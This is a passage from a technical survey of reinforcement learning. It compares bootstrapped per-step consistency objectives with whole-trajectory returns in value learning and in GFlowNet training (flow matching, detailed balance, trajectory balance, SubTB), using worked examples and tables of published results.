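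In one experiment, critics learned from recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest played by an expert agent. When the targets were observed returns or the estimates of an already trained critic, an update on one state also reduced the loss at states up to about ten steps away. With Q-learning's bootstrapped targets, this reduction was less than a tenth as large. In a separate test of TD(λ) on Ms. Pac-Man, gradients at neighbouring states became more similar as λ approached 1.

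A small example from Bengio and colleagues suggests why. Suppose there are no rewards or discounting, and one critic gives six successive states the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, while another gives them 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2. Every residual between neighbours has a size of 1 in both cases. In the first, all the residuals are positive, so an update that raises one estimate and also raises its neighbours is right for all of them. In the second, the signs alternate, so the same update is wrong for half the states. Alternating signs were harmless in the earlier table of 100 residuals because they cancelled before reaching the first estimate, but in a network that is still learning, they make the updates work against each other.

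This may affect how well a critic handles unfamiliar states. In tasks where an agent uncovered an image piece by piece and then classified it, TD-trained agents with less interference tended to have a larger gap between training and test performance, given enough training images. The trend was weak when Bengio and colleagues pooled all the runs, and they could not fully explain the mechanism. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports a similar pattern. TD-trained networks update much like a lookup table, while updates to networks trained by policy gradients, which adjust action probabilities directly, affect other states more.

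### When a small residual hides a wrong value

DQN and its variants move an estimate towards a target. A learner can instead minimise the squared residual directly, as Baird's residual-gradient method does, which is the purest form of per-step consistency objective. Fujimoto and colleagues compared direct minimisation with Monte Carlo training and with *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which bootstraps from a target network. They used simulated walking and running robots, with a deterministic simulator and evaluated policy, so the double-sampling problem couldn't distort the results.

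With a million on-policy transitions, directly minimising the Bellman error gave the lowest Bellman error but usually the highest value error. Monte Carlo training gave the highest Bellman error but more accurate values. This is because similar errors at neighbouring states cancel in the Bellman error, as described earlier, so the objective penalises them only slightly.

Off-policy data made the mismatch much worse. Fujimoto and colleagues collected more datasets using noisy versions of the policy they were evaluating. The table shows the value error for two of their five tasks, as a fraction of the average true value.

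| Task and data | Direct: Bellman error | Direct: value error | FQE: Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, on-policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisiest | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, on-policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisiest | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On Humanoid, directly minimising the Bellman error made that error much lower with the noisiest data than with on-policy data, but the value error was about ten times higher.

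Missing data can cause this. Suppose all rewards are zero, so every true value is zero, and the log contains a single transition, from state X to state Y. It doesn't contain the action that the evaluated policy would take in Y. A critic can then value X at 99 and that action in Y at 100. The residual is 0.99 × 100 − 99, or zero, and nothing in the log contradicts either number. The same problem arises with the bug-fixing agent if the new policy would run the tests at some point and no agent in the old logs ever did.

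Direct minimisation can remove the residual by adjusting the value estimate for the unseen action. FQE keeps its target fixed while it trains, so it can't do this and relies on the network to generalise sensibly to that action. FQE worked better than direct minimisation on every off-policy dataset in the study. Since FQE also bootstraps one step at a time, the results are stronger evidence against the squared residual as an objective than against bootstrapping. With on-policy data, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated among critics trained by the same method, so minimising the residual was still a workable way to train.

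### A billion transitions and a combination lock

Park and colleagues asked whether more data would let offline reinforcement learning, which trains on a fixed dataset, master long tasks. Of their four simulated robot tasks, one involves moving many cubes into place, two involve solving a "Lights Out" button puzzle with a robot arm, and one involves steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The agent had to learn to reach any goal by training on recordings of scripted behaviour, such as pressing random buttons. The datasets ranged from 1 million to 1 billion transitions.

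The researchers tried to rule out other causes of failure. They gave the agent exact positions instead of images and dropped some goals that would have required it to generalise beyond the data. They also checked that the same data-collection scripts were good enough to solve versions with fewer objects.

None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all four failed completely on the cubes. Networks of up to 591 million parameters, 35 times larger than before, helped on some tasks but didn't master them. Bootstrapping can't be the only problem, however, because the methods that failed on the cubes included pure imitation, which has no critic, and a contrastive method that doesn't use TD.

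Park and colleagues isolated the effect of bootstrapping with a simpler task called a combination lock. The lock has H states in a row, each with two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the end. The researchers trained one-step and 64-step DQNs on locks with 256 to 4,096 states, using data that covered the whole lock.

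The one-step version got worse faster as the lock grew. Both versions had similar residuals, but the one-step critic's values were much less accurate, and its errors grew with distance from the end. This is the accumulation from the example of 100 residuals, measured in a trained network. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks gave little or no improvement.

The 64-step critic's advantage should depend on how the residuals combine. With 4,096 states, a reward passes through about 4,096 bootstrapped estimates in the one-step version and 64 in the 64-step version. If the residuals are equally large and all have the same sign, the 64-step critic's error at the start is 64 times smaller. If they behave like independent noise, as in Xu and colleagues' later model, it is only 8 times smaller.

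The test also favours long returns, because the lock is deterministic and adds no noise to a 64-step return. The result is therefore good evidence that bias accumulates, but it can't show how much noise would offset the gain on a less predictable task.

On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues added n-step returns to one of the TD methods and changed nothing else. This substantially improved results on many tasks, including the level at which performance stopped rising. They also shortened the policy's horizon by splitting the policy in two. A high-level policy picks an intermediate goal, and a low-level policy chooses actions to reach it. Splitting the imitation policy helped on a different set of tasks, and on the cube tasks it was hard to score above zero without such a split.

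Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. It samples several intermediate goals from an imitation policy, picks the one with the highest value under an n-step critic, and uses a second imitation policy to choose the individual movements. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither fully solved them. The n-step methods also rely on the assumption that short stretches of the recorded behaviour are close to optimal. If the recorded robot wandered for most of those steps, its return is a poor guide to what a better policy could achieve.

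### Where waiting for the return does worse

The experiments so far mostly favour less bootstrapping. *TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018) reports more evenly balanced results. It compares n-step Q-learning with Q_MC, a Monte Carlo version that predicts only the rewards of the next 32 steps. In the main task, an agent in a first-person 3D maze steadily loses health and has to find health kits.

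They also varied n in Q-learning from 1 up to the full trajectory. Twenty steps worked best on the three tasks they tried, and both very short and very long returns did worse. The version that used the whole discounted return was therefore not competitive, and the success of Q_MC supports using a short window.

With that limit, Monte Carlo did surprisingly well. When the reward changed from +1 per health kit to the noisier change in health, Q_MC's result changed by only 1%, while the TD methods' results dropped much more, especially with five-step returns. Q_MC also performed best when rewards were delayed, and it matched 20-step Q-learning when health kits were rare.

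Bootstrapping did better when the task ended at the first health kit, so that all the useful information came from the final state. Twenty-step Q-learning scored 75.9, five-step 74.3 and Q_MC 43.3. TD can carry a final reward back to every earlier state, while Q_MC doesn't use rewards beyond its window. TD was also better on small grid worlds and on the Atari games overall.

The difference seems to come partly from how well each method learns to interpret images. In a combat task, Amiranashvili and colleagues trained a network with one method, froze the layers that process the image, and retrained the top layers. Twenty-step Q-learning scored 18.0 with image layers it had trained itself and 31.8 with layers trained by Q_MC. Bengio and colleagues found that updates from bootstrapped targets carried over less well between similar views, which may explain this result.

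### Trajectories that cross

The best theoretical argument for TD is based on data shared between trajectories. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, by Cheikhi and Russo, relates TD's advantage to how soon trajectories cross.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent can start with either of two commands that lead to the same state, from which it succeeds half the time. The learner has 100 trajectories for each command. Monte Carlo estimates each command's value from its own 100 results, with a standard error of 0.05, so the difference has a standard error of 0.07. One command will usually look better by luck. Once its estimates settle, TD gives both commands the value of the shared state, which it estimates from all 200 results. The estimated difference is then exactly zero, which is correct, and choosing an action requires only that difference.

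TD's advantage over Monte Carlo depends on different trajectories reaching the same state. If the state records everything the agent has done, two trajectories that diverge never reach the same state again. With a table of values, TD then has no extra data to share between them, so it converges to the same estimates as Monte Carlo. A neural network could still share information between similar states, as a critic for a language model would have to.

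*On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) extended this argument to learners that keep updating on new data. The paper used Kearns and Singh's round-by-round set-up to prove that, for any n, the variance of n-step TD eventually settles at or below that of Monte Carlo with one round's data. The bootstrapped estimates contain data from earlier rounds, so a TD target effectively averages over more trajectories.

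TD is no less noisy than Monte Carlo if every trajectory from a state leads to the same next estimate, since averaging copies of one number doesn't reduce its noise. Pan and Schölkopf showed this with eight states in a ring. When the agent always moved forward, TD settled at the same error as Monte Carlo for returns of 4, 16 and 64 steps. When the agent had a 25% chance of staying where it was, TD's error fell below Monte Carlo's, and shorter returns ended up more accurate.

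These results apply only to tables, and Pan and Schölkopf leave open whether they hold when the data come from a single continuing run.

### Predicting whether a robot will succeed

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, compared the two kinds of target in a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They trained the model to estimate, from recent camera images, the probability that a robot would complete its task. The training data were 1,600 simulated attempts from LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks, and the only label for each attempt was its final result.

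The Monte Carlo version used the final result as the target at every step. The TD version used a target network's prediction at the next step, and the final result only at the end. If that prediction is accurate, the TD target has lower variance. For example, suppose the chance of success is now 0.3 and will be either 0.2 or 0.4 after the next step, with equal probability. The TD target has a variance of 0.01, while the final result has a variance of 0.21.

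Each cell in the table below lists the TD score, then the Monte Carlo score. "Forward order" measures whether predictions rise during an expert demonstration, and "reverse order" measures whether they fall when the same demonstration is played backwards. "Final error" is the mean squared error of the last prediction. "Separation" measures how well predictions distinguish successes from failures. Higher scores are better on every measure except final error.

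| Task group | Forward order | Reverse order | Final error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.87 / 0.24 | 0.73 / 0.17 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.98 / 0.96 |
| Object | 0.90 / 0.35 | 0.88 / 0.51 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Goal | 0.84 / 0.35 | 0.74 / 0.32 | 0.07 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 |
| Long | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.73 / 0.48 | 0.08 / 0.05 | 0.93 / 0.80 |
| Average | 0.84 / 0.37 | 0.77 / 0.37 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.93 |

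TD followed events within an attempt much better than Monte Carlo did. In one failed attempt, where the robot never grasped the object, the Monte Carlo version kept predicting a fairly high chance of success, while the TD version's prediction stayed low. Monte Carlo was slightly better at the last prediction, where little is left to bootstrap.

The two ordering scores reward predictions that rise steadily, so a perfectly accurate model could predict values near 1 throughout an expert demonstration and score badly. None of the four measures tests whether a prediction of 0.6 halfway through an attempt means a 60% chance of success. The comparison also covers only the predictors, not robots trained with them.

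On the Spatial tasks, Wu and colleagues got the best results when they refreshed the target network every 16 training steps. Longer intervals generally made predictions worse because the targets became out of date.

### What should decide the length of the return

A long horizon is the clearest reason to bootstrap less often, because a consistent bias can accumulate with each bootstrap. In these experiments, returns of 10 to 64 steps were enough to bring large gains. Amiranashvili and colleagues' results suggest that waiting until the end of the trajectory can add enough noise to cancel those gains.

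Short returns have an advantage when many trajectories pass through the same states, or through states that the network correctly treats as similar, because each bootstrapped estimate then draws on much more data than a single return does.

Noise can favour either per-step or whole-trajectory objectives. Random events late in a trajectory make full returns vary, and bootstrapping averages over those events. But noisy rewards and complicated images can make the critic's estimates unreliable, and a learner that uses short returns then trains on those errors.

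If the data come from the current policy, divergence is less of a concern, and choosing between one-step targets and long returns is mostly a tradeoff between bias and noise. Old data make both options worse, because one-step targets can rely on estimates that the data never correct, and long returns include actions that the current policy would no longer take. Target networks help with the uncorrected estimates but not with the outdated actions.

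The bug-fixing agent's tasks are long and its trajectories almost never revisit exactly the same state, which favours longer returns. But a single pass-or-fail result at the end is a very noisy training signal, and that noise favours shorter ones.

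## GFlowNets move from local balance to trajectory balance, 2017 to 2022

*Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) introduced *path consistency learning* (PCL), which avoids the problem with long returns from old data by using a consistency condition that holds along any path, whatever policy produced it. PCL was the forerunner of the whole-trajectory losses for generative flow networks (GFlowNets). In GFlowNets, researchers could compare per-step and whole-trajectory consistency objectives that have the same correct solution. In that comparison, "less stable" mostly means slow credit assignment and error that grows with the horizon, not divergence.

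### A condition that holds for bad actions too

PCL adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. On each step the agent receives r − τ log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and τ sets the size of the bonus. Rare actions earn a larger bonus. Nachum and colleagues proved that the best policy under this reward, together with its value function V, satisfies a simple equation. Without discounting, and when each action has only one possible result, it is

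V(s) = r − τ log π(a|s) + V(s′)

where s′ is the next state. The equation holds for every action, including bad ones. Suppose two actions both end the task, with rewards of 1 and 0, and τ = 1. The best policy then chooses the first action with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. Reward plus bonus is 1 + 0.31 for the first and 0 + 1.31 for the second, so both add up to 1.31, the value of the state. Q-learning has no such bonus, so a reward that follows a poor action is weak evidence about the value of the best one.

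Adding the equation up over d steps cancels the values in the middle, just as TD residuals telescope. PCL squares what remains:

(sum of rewards) − τ × (sum of log π) + V(s_{t+d}) − V(s_t)

Nachum and colleagues tested PCL on a synthetic decision tree and on tasks such as copying strings and adding numbers. PCL roughly matched A3C, an actor-critic method, on the easier tasks and clearly beat it on the harder ones. It also beat a DQN variant on every task. However, they fixed d at 3 for the tree and 10 for the other tasks, so the results can't show how much the longer paths contributed.

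If the next state is random, the squared path residual has the same bias that Baird's double sampling removes. GFlowNets mostly avoid this bias because each action leads to a fixed next state.

### Building objects in proportion to their reward

A GFlowNet builds an object one piece at a time, and training aims to make the probability of each finished object proportional to its reward. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for problems like drug discovery, where the reward is a rough estimate of how well a molecule binds to a protein. Because the estimate is rough, chemists want to test a varied batch of promising molecules instead of many copies of the top scorer.

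The main difficulty is that there are usually many ways to build the same object. In a tutorial, Bengio, Malkin and Jain (2022) give the example of a Lego boat, which a builder can assemble in an enormous number of orders.

Suppose a molecule consists of two fragments, each of type A or B, and their order doesn't matter. The rewards are 1 for AA, 4 for AB and 3 for BB, so sampling in proportion to reward should produce them with probabilities 1/8, 1/2 and 3/8. But AB can be built in two ways, because either fragment can come first. A policy that makes each trajectory's probability proportional to the final reward counts AB twice and produces it with probability 8/12, or 2/3. Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) illustrate this bias with a graph of the same shape in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*. Bengio, Jain and colleagues point out that the bias can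 grow exponentially with trajectory length, because large molecules can be built in many more orders than small ones.

GFlowNets correct for this by treating probability like water in a network of pipes. In this example, 8 litres enter at the empty molecule, and 1 litre leaves at AA, 4 at AB and 3 at BB. If half of AB's water arrives through A and half through B, the flows are as follows.

| Step | Flow | Probability of taking the step |
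|---|---|---|
| Empty → A | 3 | 3/8 |
| Empty → B | 5 | 5/8 |
| A → AA | 1 | 1/3 |
| A → AB | 2 | 2/3 |
| B → AB | 2 | 2/5 |
| B → BB | 3 | 3/5 |

The probability of each step is the flow along it divided by the total flow through the state where it begins. The policy builds AB through A with probability 3/8 × 2/3 and through B with probability 5/8 × 2/5. Each product is 1/4, so the policy builds AB half the time, as it should.

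AB's water could also arrive in other proportions. If 3 litres came through A and 1 through B, then 4 litres would flow through each, and the policy would choose either first fragment with equal probability. AB would still appear half the time. Many policies are therefore correct, one for each way of splitting the flow among the paths that lead to an object.

### Three losses with the same solution

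The standard losses use five quantities. F(s) is the flow through state s, and Z is the flow at the start, which should equal the sum of all rewards. R(x) is the reward of the finished object x. The *forward policy* P_F(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and the *backward policy* P_B(s|s′) is the fraction of the flow into s′ that comes from s. Each loss is the square of a residual:

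- **Flow matching**, at one state: log (total flow in) − log (total flow out)
- **Detailed balance**, on one step: log [F(s) P_F(s′|s)] − log [F(s′) P_B(s|s′)]
- **Trajectory balance**, over a complete trajectory: log [Z × product of all P_F] − log [R(x) × product of all P_B]

At a finished object, R(x) takes the place of the flow out in flow matching and of F(s′) in detailed balance.

Bengio, Jain and colleagues modelled the original GFlowNet loss, flow matching, on TD learning. They used logarithms because the flow near the start can be exponentially larger than the flow near the end. A practical drawback of flow matching is that it sums the flow into a state over every possible previous state, and a molecule may have many. *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) introduced detailed balance, which avoids the sum by comparing two estimates of the flow along a single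 step. Both losses are per-step consistency objectives.

Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, removed the intermediate flows, so the network learns only the policies and the single number Z. For the trajectory that builds AB through A, the forward side is 8 × 3/8 × 2/3 = 2. The backward side is 4 × 1/2 × 1 = 2, where 1/2 is the share of AB's flow that comes from A. The residual is log 2 − log 2 = 0.

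If any of the three losses is zero everywhere, the policy samples every object with exactly the right probability. The losses differ in how quickly training approaches that solution and in what a remaining error means.

### The intermediate flows cancel

Let δ_t be the detailed balance residual on step t of a trajectory with n steps:

δ_t = log F(s_{t−1}) + log P_F(s_t|s_{t−1}) − log F(s_t) − log P_B(s_{t−1}|s_t)

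Adding up all n residuals cancels the log flow of every intermediate state. The first flow is Z and the last is R(x), which leaves

δ_1 + … + δ_n = log Z + (sum of log P_F) − log R(x) − (sum of log P_B)

The right-hand side is the trajectory balance residual. The identity is exact for any network, trained or not, as long as both losses use the same policies and Z.

If the network in the AB example estimates the flow through A as 6 instead of 3, and everything else is correct, the detailed balance residual is log (3/6) = −0.69 on the step from the empty molecule to A and log (4/2) = +0.69 on the step from A to AB. These sum to zero, so trajectory balance has no loss, while detailed balance has a loss of 0.48 on each step. The policy still samples all three molecules correctly, because it uses P_F and not F(A). Detailed balance therefore penalises some errors that don't affect the finished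 objects.

It can also penalise harmful errors too lightly. As in the earlier table, 100 residuals of +0.1 give a loss of only 0.01 per step but add up to 10. The residuals here are logarithms, so if Z is correct, the policy produces the trajectory e^10, or about 22,000, times too often. With random signs, the policy would typically produce it about 2.7 times too often or too rarely.

However, residuals distort the samples only when their sums differ between trajectories. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, write the log of the ratio between a trajectory's actual and target probability as the sum of its residuals plus a constant that is the same for all trajectories. If the residuals of every trajectory added up to 10, the estimate of Z would be about 22,000 times too high, but the policy would be exactly right.

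The resemblance to telescoping TD residuals reflects a mathematical equivalence. Deleu and colleagues proved that PCL and the version of trajectory balance for partial trajectories are the same objective up to a constant factor, when V(s) = τ log F(s) and the rewards include a correction for the backward policy. Trajectory balance is then PCL applied to complete trajectories. Detailed balance corresponds to *soft Q-learning*, a one-step form of Q-learning with the same bonus for randomness.

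### How a correction reaches the first step

Bengio, Jain and colleagues had already warned that bootstrapping might make GFlowNets hard to optimise. Whitammer and colleagues pointed out that corrections move back through a trajectory one step at a time. When a GFlowNet finds a molecule with an unexpectedly high reward, only the residual at the end of the trajectory is large at first. Correcting it changes the flow estimate for the last unfinished molecule, which creates an inconsistency one step earlier. Training has to visit that earlier state again before the correction can move another step back.

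A chain of 100 states shows how slow this can be. Each state has its own table entry and only one possible next state, and the network initially underestimates the reward at the end. Detailed balance follows the full gradient of the squared residual, like Baird's residual-gradient method, so an update that raises an earlier flow estimate also lowers the later one. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, the first state's log flow needs about 38,000 trajectories to move halfway to its correct value. TD(0) needed about 1,000 on a similar chain. Trajectory balance adjusts Z directly and needs 7 trajectories, the same number as Monte Carlo training.

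The chain exaggerates the gap, since practical networks share parameters between states and use better optimisers. It also has only one path, so it can't illustrate the main weakness of trajectory balance. The trajectory loss has the same gradient with respect to every log P_F along the path. If one bad choice causes the whole error, trajectory balance corrects the other choices just as strongly, and only further trajectories can distinguish the bad choice from the others.

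### Grids and molecules

Whitammer and colleagues compared the losses on four tasks. The simplest was the *hypergrid*, where an agent starts in one corner of a grid, increases one coordinate at a time and decides when to stop. The reward is high near the corners and low in the wide regions between them. One grid had four dimensions with 8 positions in each, and the other had two dimensions with 64. Both have 4,096 possible end points, but the longest path takes 28 moves on the first and 126 on the second.

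All three losses reached the same final error on both grids. Detailed balance and trajectory balance tended to converge faster than flow matching, and trajectory balance was slightly faster than detailed balance on the four-dimensional grid. This fits poorly with the slow-credit explanation, which predicts a larger advantage on the grid with longer paths.

Networks also converged much faster on the 64 × 64 grid when they learned the backward policy instead of using a fixed, uniform one. With a fixed backward policy, only one forward policy is correct, while a network that learns both can settle on any of many correct combinations. On large grids, some networks found a simple one, moving all the way in one direction before moving in the other.

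The second task was the molecule problem of Bengio, Jain and colleagues, with about 10^16 possible molecules. Each trajectory had at most 8 steps, but the agent chose from roughly 100 to 2,000 actions at each step. Whitammer and colleagues measured the correlation between the log probability of producing a molecule and its log reward, using molecules the networks had not seen in training. A perfect GFlowNet would have a correlation of 1. Trajectory balance had a significantly higher correlation than either per-step loss across 16 combinations of settings, with three runs of each. It also produced more varied molecules than flow matching.

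With only 8 steps, a correction doesn't have far to travel, so slow credit may not be the whole explanation for this result either.

Trajectory balance also ran up to five times faster than flow matching on the molecules, though the speed-up was smaller on newer hardware. Most of the speed-up came from not evaluating the network on every possible previous state. Detailed balance, a per-step loss, avoids this too. The speed-up is therefore a good reason to avoid flow matching, but it doesn't favour whole-trajectory losses over per-step losses in general.

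### The same 120 bits in longer or shorter trajectories

The third task tested the effect of the horizon more directly. The networks wrote 120-bit strings, and the reward depended on how close a string was to the nearest of 60 hidden target strings. Whitammer and colleagues divided the string into words of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 bits, and the network wrote one word per step. Longer words reduced the number of steps from 120 to as few as 12 without changing the possible strings or their rewards.

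A network that writes from left to right can reach each partial string in only one way, so P_B is always 1. Flow matching and detailed balance then become the same loss, and the comparison is simply between local and trajectory-level training. (Language models also write from left to right, so the same simplification applies when researchers train them with trajectory balance.)

| Bits per word | Steps per string | Choices per step |
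|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 2 |
| 2 | 60 | 4 |
| 4 | 30 | 16 |
| 6 | 20 | 64 |
| 8 | 15 | 256 |
| 10 | 12 | 1,024 |

Trajectory balance gave the highest correlation between a string's probability and its reward at every word length. Flow matching improved as the words became longer and the trajectories shorter, which the slow-credit explanation predicts. With one-bit words, trajectory balance also found more of the hidden targets and found them sooner.

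The test isn't perfectly controlled, because longer words also mean more choices per step. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that shorter trajectories generally require the network to learn a more complicated decision at each step. Whitammer and colleagues report that having many choices also hurts flow matching. If so, flow matching improved despite the harder decisions, and the test may understate how much long trajectories hurt it. The test is the strongest evidence in their paper for an effect of trajectory length.

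In the fourth task, the networks generated peptides, chains of up to 60 amino acids, that might kill microbes. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that a peptide was antimicrobial. Whitammer and colleagues generated 2,048 peptides with each method and kept the 100 with the highest rewards. They measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one of these 100 peptides into another.

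| Method | Mean reward of top 100 | Diversity of top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 18.35 ± 1.65 |
| Flow matching / detailed balance | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 12.61 ± 1.32 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.80 ± 0.01 | 8.36 ± 1.44 |
| Actor-critic with a randomness bonus | 0.79 ± 0.02 | 7.32 ± 0.76 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 12.56 ± 1.45 |

The ranges are standard errors over three runs. The difference in reward between trajectory balance and the local loss is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.06, so it could easily be chance. The difference in diversity is nearly three standard errors, which is more convincing. Nobody tested these peptides on microbes, so a high reward means only that the classifier rated them highly.

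### Shared parameters and noisy gradients

Whitammer and colleagues recommended trajectory balance as the default loss for GFlowNets, but they gave reasons why slow credit assignment might matter less than their explanation suggests. All their networks share parameters between states, so an update near the end of a trajectory also changes the estimates near the beginning. Training also visits each early state much more often than each late one, because all trajectories start in the same place and then spread out.

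Slow credit assignment should also matter less when unfinished objects have informative scores, because a local loss then doesn't have to pass all the reward information back from the finished object. Deleu and colleagues tested detailed balance with such intermediate rewards and got mixed results. Trajectory balance did better overall at choosing values for six related variables. In building evolutionary trees, detailed balance had the higher correlation between log probability and reward on four of six datasets. Its largest lead was 0.86 against 0.58, while trajectory balance led by less than 0.01 on the other two.

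Trajectory balance may also have noisier gradients, as whole-trajectory signals often do. In the molecule experiments, results varied more from run to run with trajectory balance than with detailed balance, and Whitammer and colleagues suggested that noisy gradients were the cause.

They also proved a connection with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that adjusts the probability of a whole trajectory according to its result. If the trajectories come from the current policy and the backward policy is fixed, the trajectory balance gradient is on average proportional to REINFORCE's gradient for matching the target distribution. REINFORCE is known for high variance.

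Near the correct solution, though, trajectory balance is less noisy than REINFORCE, because its residual is close to zero on every trajectory, while a Monte Carlo return stays noisy even when the critic is exactly right. Noise in trajectory balance is therefore mainly a problem earlier in training, when the residuals are large and differ widely between trajectories.

Long trajectories also use more memory. *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, a 2024 paper on image generators, notes that trajectory balance has to keep the whole sampling sequence in memory to compute its gradient, or spend time recomputing parts of it. Detailed balance can train on individual steps.

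Whitammer and colleagues pointed to losses on partial trajectories as a possible compromise. One of these, SubTB(λ), from *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability* (2022), approaches detailed balance as λ nears 0 and trajectory balance as λ becomes very large.

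## What a small balance loss guarantees, and the return of local losses, 2022 to 2026

Detailed balance applies a balance condition to single steps and trajectory balance applies it to whole paths, but the same condition holds for any stretch in between. SubTB(λ), which Kanika Madan and colleagues introduced in *Learning GFlowNets from partial episodes for improved convergence and stability*, trains on all of these stretches at once. Researchers then studied how wrong the samples can be when a balance loss is small but not zero, a question that earlier comparisons had mostly skipped. In this work, "less stable" mostly means noisy gradients or error that grows with the horizon, though a kind of divergence appears once paths can loop.

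For the stretch from state s_i to state s_j, the residual is

log [F(s_i) × product of P_F] − log [F(s_j) × product of P_B]

where the products run over the steps between the two states. This equals the sum of the detailed balance residuals on those steps. A trajectory of n steps contains n(n + 1)/2 stretches, or 5,050 for 100 steps. SubTB(λ) squares all these residuals and averages them, with a weight proportional to λ^k on a stretch of k steps, so small values of λ favour single steps and large values favour long stretches. Unlike the λ in TD(λ), this one can be greater than 1.

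Madan and colleagues used λ = 0.9 on their grids, which makes the loss much more local than λ = 1 does. On a 100-step trajectory, the average stretch is about 9 steps long at λ = 0.9, compared with 34 steps at λ = 1, where all stretches count equally. Using every stretch adds little computation, because the neural network still evaluates each state only once and the extra work is simple arithmetic on its outputs.

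### Measuring the noise in each gradient

Trajectory balance compares the first half of a path with the reward and policy terms of the sampled second half, which varies from one sample to the next. SubTB(λ) can instead compare the first half with log F(s), a learned estimate for the middle state. This should reduce noise and add bias, much as a critic does in reinforcement learning.

Madan and colleagues measured both effects on an 8 × 8 hypergrid. They gave every flow and every policy its own table entries so that parameter sharing couldn't affect the results. At intervals during training, they sampled 1,024 trajectories and computed the gradient for the whole set, then for groups of 64, the batch size used in training. They compared the gradients' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Detailed balance gave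 the most consistent gradients, trajectory balance the least consistent, and SubTB(λ) fell in between.

Because a consistent gradient can still point in the wrong direction, Madan and colleagues also compared each small-batch gradient with the trajectory balance gradient from all 1,024 trajectories. In the middle of training, the small-batch SubTB(λ) gradient was closer to this reference than the small-batch trajectory balance gradient was. The local estimates reduced the error from noise by more than they increased the error from bias.

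The advantage depends on the batch size. Averaging over more trajectories reduces noise but not bias, so with a large enough batch, trajectory balance gives the better estimate of its own gradient. The test also covers only one small grid, with a policy trained with SubTB(λ).

### Proteins of 237 amino acids

On larger tasks, Madan and colleagues compared the losses by the mean reward of the best 100 sequences in a sample. The peptide task is the one Whitammer and colleagues used. The protein task has 237-step trajectories, and its reward comes from a model trained on measurements of how brightly proteins fluoresce.

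| Task | Steps | Local loss | Trajectory balance | SubTB(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial peptides | up to 60 | 0.78 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| Fluorescent proteins | 237 | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 0.76 ± 0.19 | 1.18 ± 0.10 |

On the proteins, the local loss barely beat a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which scored 0.28. The ranges are standard errors over three runs. Trajectory balance beats the local loss by slightly more than two standard errors, and SubTB(λ) beats trajectory balance by about two, so neither gap is certain. The gap between SubTB(λ) and the local loss is nearly seven standard errors. Madan and colleagues speculate that SubTB(λ) helps more on longer sequences. Both rows fit that explanation, but the two tasks also have different reward scales.

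A GFlowNet can find 100 excellent sequences without sampling in proportion to the reward. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, Da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) showed that the average reward of the best samples is an unreliable guide to how well a sampler matches its target. They proposed flow consistency in subgraphs, a measure that compares the model's probabilities with the rewards within many small sets of finished objects.

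On the hypergrid, Madan and colleagues could compare the samples with the exact target, so those results don't have this problem. SubTB(λ) converged faster than trajectory balance on every grid size and varied less between runs. When they lowered the reward between the corners to 0.0001, trajectory balance failed to find all the high-reward regions on any grid larger than 8 × 8, while SubTB(λ) still performed well.

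### The same imbalance near the root and near the end

A small residual may do more harm on some steps than on others. Da Silva and colleagues studied this with a tree in which every state has g possible next states, every path has h steps, and all finished objects have equal rewards. They began with a perfect GFlowNet, added extra flow δ to one of the first steps, and let it continue down to the finished objects. If the correct total flow is F, the error in the samples lies between two limits:

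(1 − 1/g) × δ/(F + δ) ≤ error ≤ (1 − 1/g^h) × δ/(F + δ)

The error here is the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal. With two choices per step, 10 steps, F = 1 and δ = 0.1, it lies between 4.5% and 9.1%. It is 4.5% if the extra flow spreads evenly over the 512 objects reachable from the affected step, and 9.1% if it all ends up at a single object.

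Detailed balance compares the logarithms of two flows, so its loss depends on their ratio, not their size. In the example, the affected first step has a flow of 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the estimates below it stay correct, the squared residual on that step is (log 1.2)², or 0.033, and 4.5% of the probability is misplaced. The same ratio on the last step to a single object gives the same squared residual but misplaces only about 0.02% of the probability.

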